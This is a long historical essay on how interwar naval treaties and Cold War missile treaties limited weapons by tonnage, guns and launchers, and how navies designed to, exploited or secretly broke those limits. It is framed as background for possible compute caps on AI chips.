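# Weapons designed to treaty definitions, and what they suggest about AI chips under compute caps

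## How treaties turn weapons into numbers

Arms-control treaties limit weapons by properties that governments can measure, such as the weight of a ship, the bore of its guns or the number of launchers for a missile. Between 1922 and 1936 the main naval powers signed three treaties that limited warships by tonnage and gun size. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements that limited long-range nuclear weapons, at first mostly by counting launchers. States built ships and missiles to fit the definitions in both sets of agreements, sometimes lawfully and sometimes not.

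Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips above set levels of computing power, and chipmakers have designed products to fall below those levels. Some researchers now propose a treaty with a compute cap, which would limit the computing power of a chip, a cluster of chips or a training run. Its drafters would have to choose numbers that chip designers cannot easily work around.

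### Why negotiators count tons and launchers

A government fears a rival navy's ability to win a battle. That ability depends on guns, armour, speed and range, but also on crew training and the state of the engines, and no single figure measures it. When Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921, he proposed limits on weight instead. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a history on the naval blog Naval Gazing, gives his opening figures as 600,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for Britain, 500,000 for the United States and 300,000 for Japan.

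British admirals immediately disagreed about the measure. In a press report from that month, held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Vice-Admiral Mark Kerr called capital-ship tonnage a sound basis for comparing the three navies. Admiral Sir Percy Scott thought changes in naval and air warfare made it insane to build battleships at all. If he was right, their tonnage was a poor guide to future strength.

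Even so, tonnage had practical merits. Guns, armour and engines all add weight, so a weight limit forces a designer to give up some of one to get more of another. Diplomats could also divide tons into shares. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) allots 525,000 tons of replacement capital ships each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. Other navies could roughly check a declared weight, because a ship's length, beam and draft indicate how much water it displaces.

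A commentary in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Great Britain* (1924) shows how much the tonnage figure missed. Admiral Coontz, who commanded the American fleet, had complained that his battle fleet could not manoeuvre at more than 10 knots because the ships were in poor repair, and that thirteen of the older capital ships needed modern machinery and other equipment. Those thirteen still counted at their full weight for treaty purposes. The commentary concluded that tonnage, gun-power and authorised crew numbers could not measure a naval standard.

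American negotiators met the same difficulty with missiles. They feared for the survival of their forces, especially the intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. The danger to a silo depends on the number and accuracy of the warheads aimed at it, and neither was easy to see from space. According to The Space Review, the early CORONA reconnaissance satellites could show buildings, submarines and aircraft, but not the technical details of many of them. A silo, however, is large, fixed and slow to build. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) that dealt with offensive weapons, therefore froze the construction of launchers but did not limit the number of warheads.

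Critics thought launchers were the wrong thing to count. *Reflections The SALT Process*, an essay on the talks, describes a land-based launcher as a hole in the ground and objects that warheads are what kill people. Rowny, an American general who took part in the SALT II negotiations and later led the American side in the START talks, compared SALT II to limiting rifle tubes but not bullets. He recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets were adding warheads to their missiles and making them more accurate while the negotiators counted launchers.

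His comparison is somewhat unfair to SALT II. Under the treaty text in the State Department's *SALT II* (1979), neither side could test or deploy an ICBM with more than ten warheads, and each could have at most 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs (multiple warheads that can each strike a different target). The treaty therefore capped the warheads on these missiles at 8,200 per side. But the United States had only about 1,000 silos to protect, so the cap did little to address the original fear.

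### Metrics, thresholds and category boundaries

A metric is the quantity that a rule measures, such as ship tonnage or number of launchers. A threshold is the value of the metric at which the rule begins to apply or to forbid something. The Washington delegates set two thresholds for capital ships. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and a country's replacement ships could not together exceed the total set for that country. A navy could have more ships if it built smaller ones, but at the full 35,000 tons, the totals allowed fifteen ships each for the United States and the British Empire, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

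The delegates limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no national total. A country that built a smaller cruiser saved money but gained no treaty allowance to use on another ship, so the rules gave it no reason to build below the maximum.

A category boundary is the line between two classes of weapon that a treaty treats differently. A New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1922, held by the National Library of New Zealand, described the whole Washington Treaty scheme as based on the distinction between capital ships and auxiliary ships. Any new warship other than an aircraft carrier was a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Capital ships counted against the national total, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. A ship of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns was subject to neither restriction.

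Later treaties added boundaries between types of warship. The London treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) split cruisers into two groups at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches and set separate tonnage limits for each group. The United States got 180,000 tons of the larger-gunned type and 143,500 of the smaller. The British Commonwealth, which wanted many cruisers more than powerful ones, got 146,800 and 192,200. In the second London treaty (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*), the signatories of 1936 tried to create a gap in size between cruisers and battleships. Until 1943 they could not normally lay down a cruiser above 8,000 tons or a capital ship between 10,000 and 17,500 tons.

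SALT II based one of its boundaries on a missile's test history instead of a numerical threshold. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, including any that carried a single warhead. The rule could overcount MIRVed missiles, but neither side had to inspect the inside of the other's nose cones to apply it.

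Even a count of warheads was partly a convention. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) limited each side to 6,000 "accountable" warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, an American heavy bomber could carry up to twenty long-range cruise missiles, but each of the first 150 such bombers counted as carrying ten. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried.

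### Standard displacement

A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so its displacement is its weight. That weight changes daily as the ship burns fuel and uses up stores, and in 1921 the navies differed on when to measure it. The Washington delegates settled on a single measure, standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with its armament, ammunition, provisions, drinking water and stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Reserve feed water is the spare supply of fresh water that the boilers turn into steam.

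Leaving out fuel is surprising, since a battleship could carry thousands of tons of it. Naval Gazing explains that the more obvious method was to weigh each ship with a fixed fraction, such as half or two-thirds, of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than, for example, an Italian cruiser built for the Mediterranean. Every ton of fuel counted would have left a ton less for guns or armour. The compromise of excluding fuel reduced this handicap but did not remove it, because a long-range ship still needed a hull big enough to hold the fuel.

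No ship ever went to sea in this condition, so the figure depended on calculation. It also depended on what the owner said the ship would carry, because the definition covers stores "intended to be carried in war". The ton was the long ton of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kilograms), so the cruiser limit was 10,160 metric tons. Ships already complete in 1922 kept the ratings their own navies had given them, so the new definition applied only to later construction.

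The powers kept the same wording for surface ships in 1930 and 1936. Their separate definition for submarines also leaves out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water.

### What the agreements limited and how each side could check

In the table, "national technical means" is the diplomatic term for a country's own satellites and other remote intelligence equipment. The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) was a Soviet-American body that discussed compliance in private. Launch-weight is the weight of a fully loaded missile, and throw-weight is the weight of the payload it can send to its target.

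| Agreement | Main limits | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Capital ships: national totals, 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns per ship. Carriers: national totals, normally 27,000 tons per ship. Other warships: 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship | Notice of the tonnage and dimensions of new capital ships and carriers; no inspection |
| London, 1930 | For the United States, Britain and Japan: total tonnage of cruisers (in two groups), destroyers and submarines | Notice within a month of keel-laying and of completion; no inspection |
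| London, 1936 | Size and guns per ship, including 35,000 tons for capital ships and 23,000 for carriers; no national totals | Yearly building programmes; details at least four months before keel-laying; no inspection |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | No new fixed ICBM launchers; ceilings on submarines and their missile launchers; no conversion of light ICBM launchers to heavy | National technical means; ban on deliberate concealment; SCC |
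| SALT II, 1979 (signed, never ratified) | 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, later 2,250; lower ceilings for MIRVed missiles; launch-weight and throw-weight of ICBMs | National technical means; ban on concealment, including some coding of test data; declared numbers; SCC |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers; 6,000 accountable warheads; 3,600 metric tons of total throw-weight | National technical means; data exchange every six months; on-site inspection; open test data |

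The naval powers relied on one another's declarations, but the 1922 treaty required them to report new construction only of capital ships and carriers. A country that built a 10,000-ton cruiser for its own navy did not have to give the others any figures until the 1930 treaty came into force. By 1936 the signatories were promising details before construction began, including designed speed and horsepower, but fewer countries were taking part. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation, told the senators considering the new treaty's ratification that Japan and Italy had not yet signed it.

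Satellites let the superpowers check each other's silos well without relying on the other side's word, but they worked less well for checking a missile's weight, so telemetry became contentious. Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile sends by radio during a test flight, and an outside listener can use it to estimate characteristics such as throw-weight. The SALT II negotiators allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where encryption impeded verification. Rowny, who had wanted a complete ban on encryption, considered the compromise meaningless. The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) took the stricter approach and required a country that tested a missile to broadcast all the telemetry from the flight unencrypted. In the treaty's first seven years, the United States also carried out 335 inspections and Russia 243, by the Arms Control Association's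 count.

The Senate never approved SALT II. President Carter asked it to delay consideration of the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each government still said it would observe the terms as long as the other did. In 1984 and 1985, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking its commitment, and in May 1986 he ended the American one.

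### Lawful design, gaps and concealed violations

Designing to the limit means choosing a design whose measured value falls at or just under a threshold. After 1922, several navies built cruisers to the treaty limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and people soon called these ships treaty cruisers. A cruiser that really weighed 10,000 tons was lawful, so a rival who disliked it could object only to the rule.

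A state can also use a gap or an undefined term in a treaty to build something another party thought the treaty prevented. The SALT I negotiators barred converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones but never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the light one it replaced, and treated it as light.

A concealed violation breaks a clear rule and succeeds only as long as the other parties don't find out. For example, Japan declared a false tonnage for its Mogami-class cruisers of the 1930s, which Naval Gazing calls probably the worst violations of the treaty weight limits.

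These kinds of conduct need different remedies. Inspectors with access to a shipyard might have caught the Mogamis, but they would have found nothing wrong with a cruiser that complied with the treaty. Better inspection would not have settled the argument over the SS-19 either, because the two governments disagreed about what counted as a "heavy" missile. SALT II defined the term, and in Article XII both sides also promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Read broadly, that promise makes exploiting a gap in the treaty a breach in itself. But the article contains no test for circumvention, and the SCC, where the two sides were to take up ambiguous cases, could not rule on them.

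## Cruisers designed to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns

The Washington limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns were slightly above the largest modern cruisers of the day, Britain's Hawkins class, which displaced just under 10,000 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. Britain wanted to keep these ships, and Naval Gazing traces the treaty limit to them.

A lower limit would have caused trouble for Britain, because two of its Hawkins ships were still unfinished in 1922. In Parliament, the navy minister attributed the delay to postwar conditions (Hansard, 1930). Article XI of the treaty applied the 10,000-ton limit to any cruiser that a power acquired or constructed (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). Under an 8,000-ton limit, Britain would probably have needed an exemption to finish the two ships, and it would then have owned cruisers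 larger than any its rivals could build.

The American navy already wanted a ship of about this size. It believed the Hawkins class was superior to all its own cruisers, and since 1918 its designers had been working on a more powerful ship that could cross the Pacific. The limits therefore met little resistance. According to a press report in Papers Past's *Washington Conference*, Japan and Italy agreed to them at a committee meeting at the end of December 1921. Only the French delegates had yet to agree, and they were waiting for instructions.

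Britain soon regretted the 10,000-ton limit. It had wanted to protect a few existing ships, but it did not want every navy to build more of them. In February 1936, when a lower limit was in sight, *Smaller Cruisers* (Papers Past) reported that the British Admiralty had always thought 10,000 tons excessive for a cruiser.

### Building programmes without a national total

The Americans had come to Washington with a plan to limit the total tonnage of cruisers as well as battleships. Britain refused because it believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. The figure came from Admiral Jellicoe, who had toured the empire in 1919 and 1920, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare. The delegates dropped the limit on total cruiser tonnage and kept only the limits on each ship.

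Britain was now free to build 70 cruisers, but it could not afford 70 ships of 10,000 tons. It could have built smaller ones, and would have preferred to, but a smaller cruiser with 6-inch guns might meet a rival's 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, which it could neither fight nor safely ignore. *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), an officer's essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, said the navy felt it needed these cruisers because they were the most powerful ships allowed in their class and because other countries had them.

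The programmes of the 1920s fit this account. France began the first of its two Duquesne-class cruisers in 1924, and Italy ordered two Trento-class ships to match them. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation* (Braisted, 1991) reports that by 1927 the British Empire had thirteen treaty cruisers under construction and Japan had eight building or planned. Congress had authorised eight in 1924, but the United States had begun only two. Money and shipyards still limited the numbers. The French navy asked for twenty-one treaty cruisers after Washington and got seven.

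The five powers designed most of the 8-inch cruisers they built after 1922 for the maximum of 10,000 tons, but a few were well below that. Japan designed its Furutaka class at about 7,100 tons, and Britain built York and Exeter at about 8,300 tons, with six guns each.

### A fixed weight budget

In a cruiser designed to the 10,000-ton limit, the hull, machinery, guns, ammunition, armour, crew and stores together could weigh no more than 10,000 tons, so a ton added to one of them had to be taken from another. Only fuel and reserve feed water did not count toward the limit.

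Steel plate one inch thick weighs about 41 pounds per square foot. If a ship's belt, the strip of armour along its waterline, is 400 feet long and 12 feet high, the two sides together cover 9,600 square feet, and each inch of thickness weighs about 175 tons. An armoured deck of the same length and 60 feet wide covers 24,000 square feet, and each inch weighs about 437 tons. Deck armour was therefore much heavier than belt armour of the same thickness, but a cruiser needed both because shells fall steeply at long range and hit the deck, while at shorter range they hit the side.

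Speed was expensive too. The power needed to drive a ship rises roughly with the cube of its speed, and often more steeply near the top. The Pensacola class, the first American treaty cruisers, had engines of 107,000 horsepower for a speed of 32.5 knots. To reach 33.5 knots, the same ship would need about 10,000 horsepower more:

107,000 × (33.5 ÷ 32.5)³ ≈ 117,000

If engines and boilers weigh about 45 pounds per horsepower, a plausible figure for the period, that knot requires about 200 tons of machinery, the weight of slightly more than an inch of belt armor. The same formula gives about 145,000 horsepower for 36 knots, close to the 150,000 of the Italian Trento class, which was designed for that speed.

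Designers could ease these trade-offs by changing the hull, though each change had its own drawbacks. A longer hull meets less resistance at high speed. The British Kent class was about 45 feet longer than Pensacola, which helps explain how it could reach 31.5 knots on only 80,000 horsepower. But a longer hull needs more steel, and if the machinery and magazines take up more of its length, it also needs a longer belt. The Italians gave Trento a narrow hull to gain speed, which made it less stable. Builders could also save weight in the hull structure. The Americans used welding in Pensacola, and the Japanese made the belt of the Myoko class part of the structure, so that the armour helped hold the ship together.

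Pensacola carried ten 8-inch guns in two triple and two twin turrets. The designers placed the heavier triple turrets above the twin ones, which allowed a slimmer bow and stern but made the ship top-heavy. This and its low bow made it roll badly and handle rough seas poorly. The next American class, Northampton, carried nine guns in three triple turrets. Giving up one gun let the designers remove a whole turret and add another deck forward.

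They also saved space by mounting all the guns of a Pensacola turret in a single slide, so the guns had to rise and fall together. The Italians did the same in Trento. Its guns were so close together that the shells disturbed each other in flight, which added to their wide scatter.

Armour made up about 16 percent of Myoko's trial displacement, a Japanese measure that includes part of the fuel. At the designed displacement of 11,850 metric tons, that is about 1,900 metric tons. Most of a ship's weight had to go to essentials such as the hull and engines. Armour was one of the few large items that a designer could cut and still meet the navy's requirements for guns and speed.

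### The first designs compared

The table lists each navy's first treaty cruisers, except for Japan, which had built smaller 8-inch cruisers before Myoko. The speeds are design speeds.

| Class | Standard displacement (long tons) | Main guns | Speed (knots) | Belt armour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensacola (United States) | 9,100 | Ten 8-inch | 32.5 | 2.5 to 4 inches |
| Kent (Britain) | about 9,800 | Eight 8-inch | 31.5 | None; thin side plating |
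| Duquesne (France) | about 10,000 | Eight 8-inch | about 34 | None |
| Trento (Italy) | about 10,340 as designed | Eight 8-inch | 36 | 2.8 inches |
| Myoko (Japan) | about 11,600 | Ten 7.9-inch, later 8-inch | 35.5 | 4 inches |

All five navies armed their ships with the largest guns the treaty allowed, or very nearly, but they differed more over speed and armour. Britain accepted the lowest speed and put its thicker armour around the magazines, where a hit could blow up the ship. France built a fast ship with almost no protection. Italy built a faster one and still gave it a thin armour belt. Japan seems to have combined heavy guns, high speed and strong armour in one ship.

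Both ships were over the 10,000-ton limit, which helps explain the last two rows. Trento's speed is also misleading, because its practical top speed in service was about 31 knots. Its sister ship Trieste reached 35.65 knots on trials, but at an unusually light weight.

None of these belts could reliably stop an 8-inch shell at ordinary fighting ranges, so a treaty cruiser was much better equipped to sink another treaty cruiser than to survive its fire. Pensacola's belt was no thicker than the armour on cruisers with 6-inch guns, and the American navy at first classed the ship as a light cruiser for that reason.

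As early as November 1926, Scientific American's *The Treaty Cruiser* questioned whether the type was worth while, with a subtitle about high speed and heavy guns "offset by poor protection". The essay of 1931 complained instead that the ships were too slow to catch many of the light cruisers they were supposed to hunt, because their designers had used the weight for guns and staying power. Both criticisms could be right about a ship with a fixed weight. In Papers Past's *Britain's New Cruisers* that January, an unnamed British authority answered criticism of the cruisers Australia and Canberra by saying that either speed or armour had to be given up. He would have kept the speed, since the ships were meant to protect trade routes.

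The British *Daily Telegraph* was harsher. In March 1931 it called the ships a hybrid "born of political expediency" and compared them to the battlecruisers that blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 (Papers Past, *Hybrid Cruisers*). It expected Britain to build no more of them, whatever the treaties allowed.

### How later ships got more armour

Pensacola came out about 900 tons below the limit, even though its armour was thin. The designers had no earlier ship built to the treaty definition against which to check their weight estimates. They saved weight wherever they could, because if the ship was too heavy the United States would break the treaty, which was worse than having a weaker ship than the treaty allowed.

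Pensacola's designers learned its true weight only when the ship was nearly complete, too late to redesign it. By the rough figures above, the unused 900 tons would have allowed about five more inches of belt armor or two more inches of deck armor, though a top-heavy ship might not have been able to carry all that weight so high up. The Northampton class was under the limit by a similar amount because the navy began building those ships before it had finished Pensacola.

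Later American designers used the spare weight for armour. The New Orleans class of the early 1930s had a belt up to five inches thick and stayed close to 10,000 tons, with nine guns and almost the same speed as before. *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, a newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers, credited weight savings for deck armour that could keep out 8-inch shells at some ranges. With the spare weight used up, designers again had to choose between armour and speed. One group in the navy wanted still thicker decks on the last three ships and would have accepted a lower speed, but the high command preferred to keep the speed.

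France had no such reserve. Its next treaty cruiser, Suffren, had a narrow belt 50 millimetres (2 inches) thick over the machinery. To offset the weight of this protection, the designers cut engine power from 120,000 horsepower to about 90,000 and accepted a speed of about 31 knots. At 45 pounds per horsepower, that cut would free about 600 tons. The last French ship of the type, Algérie, had a belt of 110 millimetres (4.3 inches) and a similar speed.

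While the two Trento-class cruisers were still under construction, Italian officers became worried about their thin armour. The navy then ordered the Zara class, which had much thicker armour but was well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

Designers therefore became better at working within the weight limit over about ten years, partly by correcting overcautious estimates and partly by giving up speed that had looked attractive on paper. The limit had not changed, so a rival could learn little about the improvement from a ship's official tonnage.

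### The Geneva conference of 1927

By 1927 the powers could see a cruiser race developing. President Coolidge called a conference in Geneva to extend the Washington Treaty's limits on total tonnage to smaller warships. Britain, the United States and Japan attended.

The American delegation proposed a total cruiser tonnage of 250,000 to 300,000 each for Britain and the United States, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan, which each country could divide as it liked. Britain wanted separate limits for two groups, with a strict cap on the number of 8-inch cruisers and a generous allowance of smaller ones. The smaller ships would have had 6-inch guns and a maximum of 7,500 tons, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019).

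The two plans were incompatible. Britain's claim to 70 or more cruisers implied a total of about 600,000 tons, twice the upper American figure. Within 300,000 tons, 70 ships would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each. The Americans eventually offered 400,000 tons, but they hoped to use 250,000 of it for 25 ships of the largest type, which Britain wanted to prevent.

Geography explains much of this. Britain had bases along the main trade routes where its cruisers could refuel, so it could use many small ships. The United States had few bases and needed ships that could travel far without refueling. The U.S. Naval Institute essay estimated that the United States needed cruisers of 9,000 tons or more where Britain could manage with 6,500. A lower limit on each ship would therefore have weakened the American navy more than the British, even though the same limit applied to both.

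Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate, had visited London twice before the conference and felt that British officials had misled him about their plans. Lord Cecil of the British delegation became so abusive towards Jones that the head of the American delegation threatened to leave. The conference ended on 4 August without an agreement.

Congress then expanded the American programme. By February 1929, the United States had thirty-three cruisers built, building or authorised, twenty-three of them with 8-inch guns. Two years earlier, it had authorised only eight 8-inch cruisers. Britain had tried to restrict these ships at Geneva, and the failure of the talks left it facing many more of them.

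### The yardstick and the limits of 1930

Jones suggested a way out in February 1929. Negotiators could use a formula to compare the value of a small cruiser with that of a 10,000-ton, 8-inch one. The American delegation put the idea forward at Geneva in April, and people called it the "yardstick". In simplified form, a navy would multiply each ship's tonnage by a factor for its age and another for its guns:

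equivalent tonnage = actual tonnage × age factor × gun factor

Britain could then have more actual tonnage than the United States, because much of Britain's was in older ships or ships with smaller guns, and both sides could still call the result parity.

The factors were hard to choose. Jones thought a 6-inch gun was worth 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. Crews could load the smaller gun by hand and fire it faster, so it delivered the same weight of shells, and he considered it just as effective at normal battle ranges. He also estimated that a cruiser would keep 60 percent of its value at the end of a twenty-year life. The General Board, the senior officers who advised the American navy, estimated 50 percent.

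A 10,000-ton, 6-inch cruiser at the end of its life would count as 5,760 tons with Jones's two factors (10,000 × 0.60 × 0.96), but as 4,800 tons with the Board's age factor and Jones's gun factor. The Board objected that the age and gun factors were subjective, and it preferred to count plain tons within each type of ship. According to Braisted, the Americans did not tell the British what values they were using. Jones's gun factor also did little to serve the formula's purpose, since it reduced the counted tonnage of a new 6-inch cruiser by only 4 percent.

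The yardstick helped bring Britain and the United States back to negotiations, but they did not write it into a treaty. By September 1929, the British had come down from seventy cruisers to fifty, with a total of 339,000 tons. The remaining argument was about how many 8-inch cruisers the United States could have. The Americans had twenty-three built, building or authorised, the General Board wanted at least twenty-one, and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald would accept eighteen. MacDonald feared that if the United States had more, Japan would demand more too, and that Australia and New Zealand would then feel threatened.

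The London treaty of 1930 limited the United States to eighteen 8-inch cruisers, the British Commonwealth to fifteen and Japan to twelve. Its separate tonnage limits for 8-inch and 6-inch cruisers added up to 323,500 tons for the United States, 339,000 for the British Commonwealth and 208,850 for Japan. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty.

Another clause of the treaty shows how closely the negotiators had worked out the balance. According to the text on NavWeaps, the United States could build 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers in place of each of its last three 8-inch cruisers. If it did so for all three, it would have 150,000 tons of 8-inch cruisers and 188,998 tons of 6-inch ones. It would then have fifteen 8-inch cruisers, the same number as Britain, and a combined total of 338,998 tons, two tons short of Britain's. The negotiators seem to have chosen the figure to equalize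 the totals, since it has no obvious connection with the fighting value of the ships.

The totals stopped the open-ended cruiser race between these three navies, but they gave the United States no reason to build smaller 8-inch ships. Its allowance of 180,000 tons for eighteen ships came to exactly 10,000 tons each. If it built one at 8,000 tons, the treaty barred it from using the other 2,000 for a nineteenth ship or transferring them to 6-inch cruisers.

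### Did the limit make cruisers larger or smaller?

The 1931 essay argues that the treaty created the large cruiser. According to the essay, several navies were building fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns before the Washington conference. The European navies had no reason from their war experience to want a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns, but after 1922 they all needed one. The essay concludes that the treaty's framers had unknowingly forced a new type on the navies and so raised naval spending. Captain Van Keuren, an American naval constructor at the London conference of 1930, also called the 8-inch cruiser "an artificial type" and objected that its designers had sacrificed protection for speed and heavy guns.

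According to Naval Gazing's history of the interwar conferences, several countries cheated on tonnage, but even a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons was better to face than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. Without a limit, each navy could have answered a rival's cruiser with a larger one, as the powers had done with battleships before 1922.

The evidence for what cruisers navies would have built without the treaty is indirect. The American navy was trying to surpass the Hawkins class before the conference met, so it would probably have built a large cruiser anyway. Wartime ships also suggest that the limit constrained American designs. The Baltimore class, which the United States began building in 1941 after the treaty limits had lapsed, carried the same nine 8-inch guns as the later treaty cruisers but displaced more than 13,000 tons. The Alaska class displaced more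 than 27,000 tons and had 12-inch guns. War had changed the requirements by then, particularly for anti-aircraft guns, so the treaty cannot explain the whole difference.

In Britain and Italy, by contrast, the 10,000-ton maximum probably did lead to larger cruisers in the 1920s than they would otherwise have built. Britain would have preferred more ships of a smaller type throughout the period, and it tried to reduce the size of cruisers in 1927. It built the Kents mainly because other navies could now build ships of that size. Italy ordered Trento for much the same reason, after France ordered Duquesne. However, an American or Japanese ship of that size could have had the same effect without any treaty.

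The 1922 limit thus restricted the United States but was too high to protect Britain from an expensive type of ship. Britain got a lower limit of 8,000 tons in the 1936 treaty, which the press expected to save about £300,000 on each new British cruiser. By then, the five Washington powers had already built or begun nearly sixty cruisers with 8-inch guns.

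## What standard displacement left out, and how false tonnage was found

The 10,000-ton limit on treaty cruisers excluded fuel and reserve feed water. Fully loaded, each of Italy's four Zara-class cruisers carried about 2,600 tons that fell outside the treaty definition. Italy also understated the weight that did count, as Japan and Germany did for some of their ships. A designer who took advantage of the exclusion for liquids could at least argue that he was following the treaty's wording, but a false declaration clearly violated the treaty.

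### Uncounted liquid

The American delegates had wanted fuel left out because their ships had to cross the Pacific, and the quantities were large. *Bismarck Technical Characteristics*, on a website about the German battleship, lists the ship at 43,978 metric tons standard and 51,760 fully loaded. The difference of nearly 7,800 metric tons is mostly fuel and water. Under a limit on full-load weight, a navy that needed only half as much fuel could have used thousands of tons for armour instead.

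Liquid can also protect a ship. When a torpedo explodes against the side, a layer of oil or water behind the outer hull slows the fragments and spreads the pressure over a wider area of the inner bulkhead. Battleship designers therefore placed fuel tanks along the sides. The treaty limit included the steel of the tanks but not the oil in them. As a ship burned the oil, its crew had to replace it with sea water to keep the protection.

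Britain's two treaty battleships, Nelson and Rodney, had side compartments meant only for water. Behind the outer hull was an air space, then a compartment the crew could flood, then a 1.5-inch steel bulkhead. A layer of water 4 feet thick, 25 feet high and 400 feet long on each side of a ship would weigh about 2,300 tons in total. The ships each had a standard displacement of about 34,000 tons, so counting that much water would have put them over the 35,000-ton limit.

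It is unclear whether the treaty required Britain to count such water. The definition includes fresh water for the crew and excludes reserve feed water, but it does not mention sea water in protective compartments. One could argue that a battleship "equipped ready for sea" in wartime has its torpedo protection filled, and the negotiators of 1930 explicitly excluded ballast water for submarines but not for surface ships. But sea water that a crew pumps in when it expects an attack is hardly equipment or stores. Naval Gazing calls keeping such compartments dry most of the time a "decent dodge", though it does not say which navies did it. In a popular version of the story, the British passed the water off as reserve feed water, but the layout of the ships does not prove that.

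A reader of the same blog says that designers also balanced gun turrets with reserve feed water instead of lead, and that the United States relabelled half the ammunition storage of a cruiser class as "emergency reserves". He gives no source for either claim, and the blog's author did not recognise the first. The ammunition trick would be hard to defend, since the definition covers all ammunition a ship is meant to carry in war.

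### The 3,000-ton allowance

The United States openly used another clause. The Washington Treaty let each power convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, and the US Navy chose the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga. According to Naval Gazing, the designers could not make them effective carriers at that weight.

The solution came from the treaty's rules on modernising old ships. Under the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, a power could rebuild its retained capital ships or carriers only to defend them against air and submarine attack. To do so, it could add up to 3,000 tons per ship in deck armour or bulges, which are extra compartments on the outside of the hull. The United States held that this allowance also applied to the two conversions. It listed each ship at 33,000 tons with a note about the allowance, though the true figure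 was 36,000.

The wording gives this reading some support, because the rule mentions aircraft carriers and the hulls of Lexington and Saratoga already existed. But the rule covers reconstructing "retained" ships and adding protection to "existing tonnage", and neither ship was finished yet. The 33,000-ton limit was already an exception written for such conversions. If every power could add 3,000 tons during conversion, the real limit would have been 36,000 tons.

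The two ships also took up less of the American carrier total than they should have. Counted at 33,000 tons each, they left 69,000 of the 135,000 tons for other carriers, rather than the 63,000 they would have left at their real weight. Other governments could see what the Americans were claiming and object to it, which they could not do with a secret excess.

### Declared and actual tonnage

The table gives standard displacement in long tons. Bismarck's figure is converted from metric tons.

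| Ships | Declared | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara class (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13 to 17 percent |
| Myoko class (Japan) | 10,000 | about 11,630 | 16 percent |
| Scharnhorst class (Germany) | 26,000 | about 32,000 | 23 percent |
| Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000 | about 43,280 | 24 percent |

Japan's Mogami class and Germany's Deutschland class also weighed more than their governments declared.

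Some accounts put the Myoko class about 3,000 tons over the treaty limit. That figure may come from comparing the ships' trial displacement, about 13,300 long tons, with the limit on standard displacement. The Japanese trial figure includes part of the fuel, which the treaty did not count.

A ship can exceed its limit without anyone planning it. Designers estimate the weight of thousands of parts before construction begins, and navies then ask for more equipment. Pensacola's designers guessed too high and ended up 900 tons under the limit, while others guessed too low. Naval Gazing notes that practically all the treaty battleships finished overweight, because their navies completed them after war had ended the limits. An overweight ship is therefore weak evidence of a plan to cheat, and what the navy knew before it ordered the ship is much better evidence.

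When Italy ordered the first two Zara-class cruisers in its 1928–1929 programme, it already knew that they would break the treaty. The naval command had wanted a cruiser with a 200-millimetre armour belt, eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 32 knots, but the designers could not fit all this into 10,000 tons. The command agreed to exceed the limit but told the designers to save weight where they could. The designers reduced the belt to 150 millimetres, left out the torpedo tubes and used lighter machinery.

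The Myoko class looks more like a design that grew. The designers planned for a trial displacement of 11,850 metric tons, but the finished ships came to about 13,500. That increase of 1,650 metric tons is almost exactly the amount by which the ships exceeded the treaty limit, as one would expect if the original design had been close to 10,000 tons. The extra weight also made the ships worse in rough seas and cut their range from 8,000 nautical miles to 7,000, which a navy preparing for war in the Pacific would hardly have chosen.

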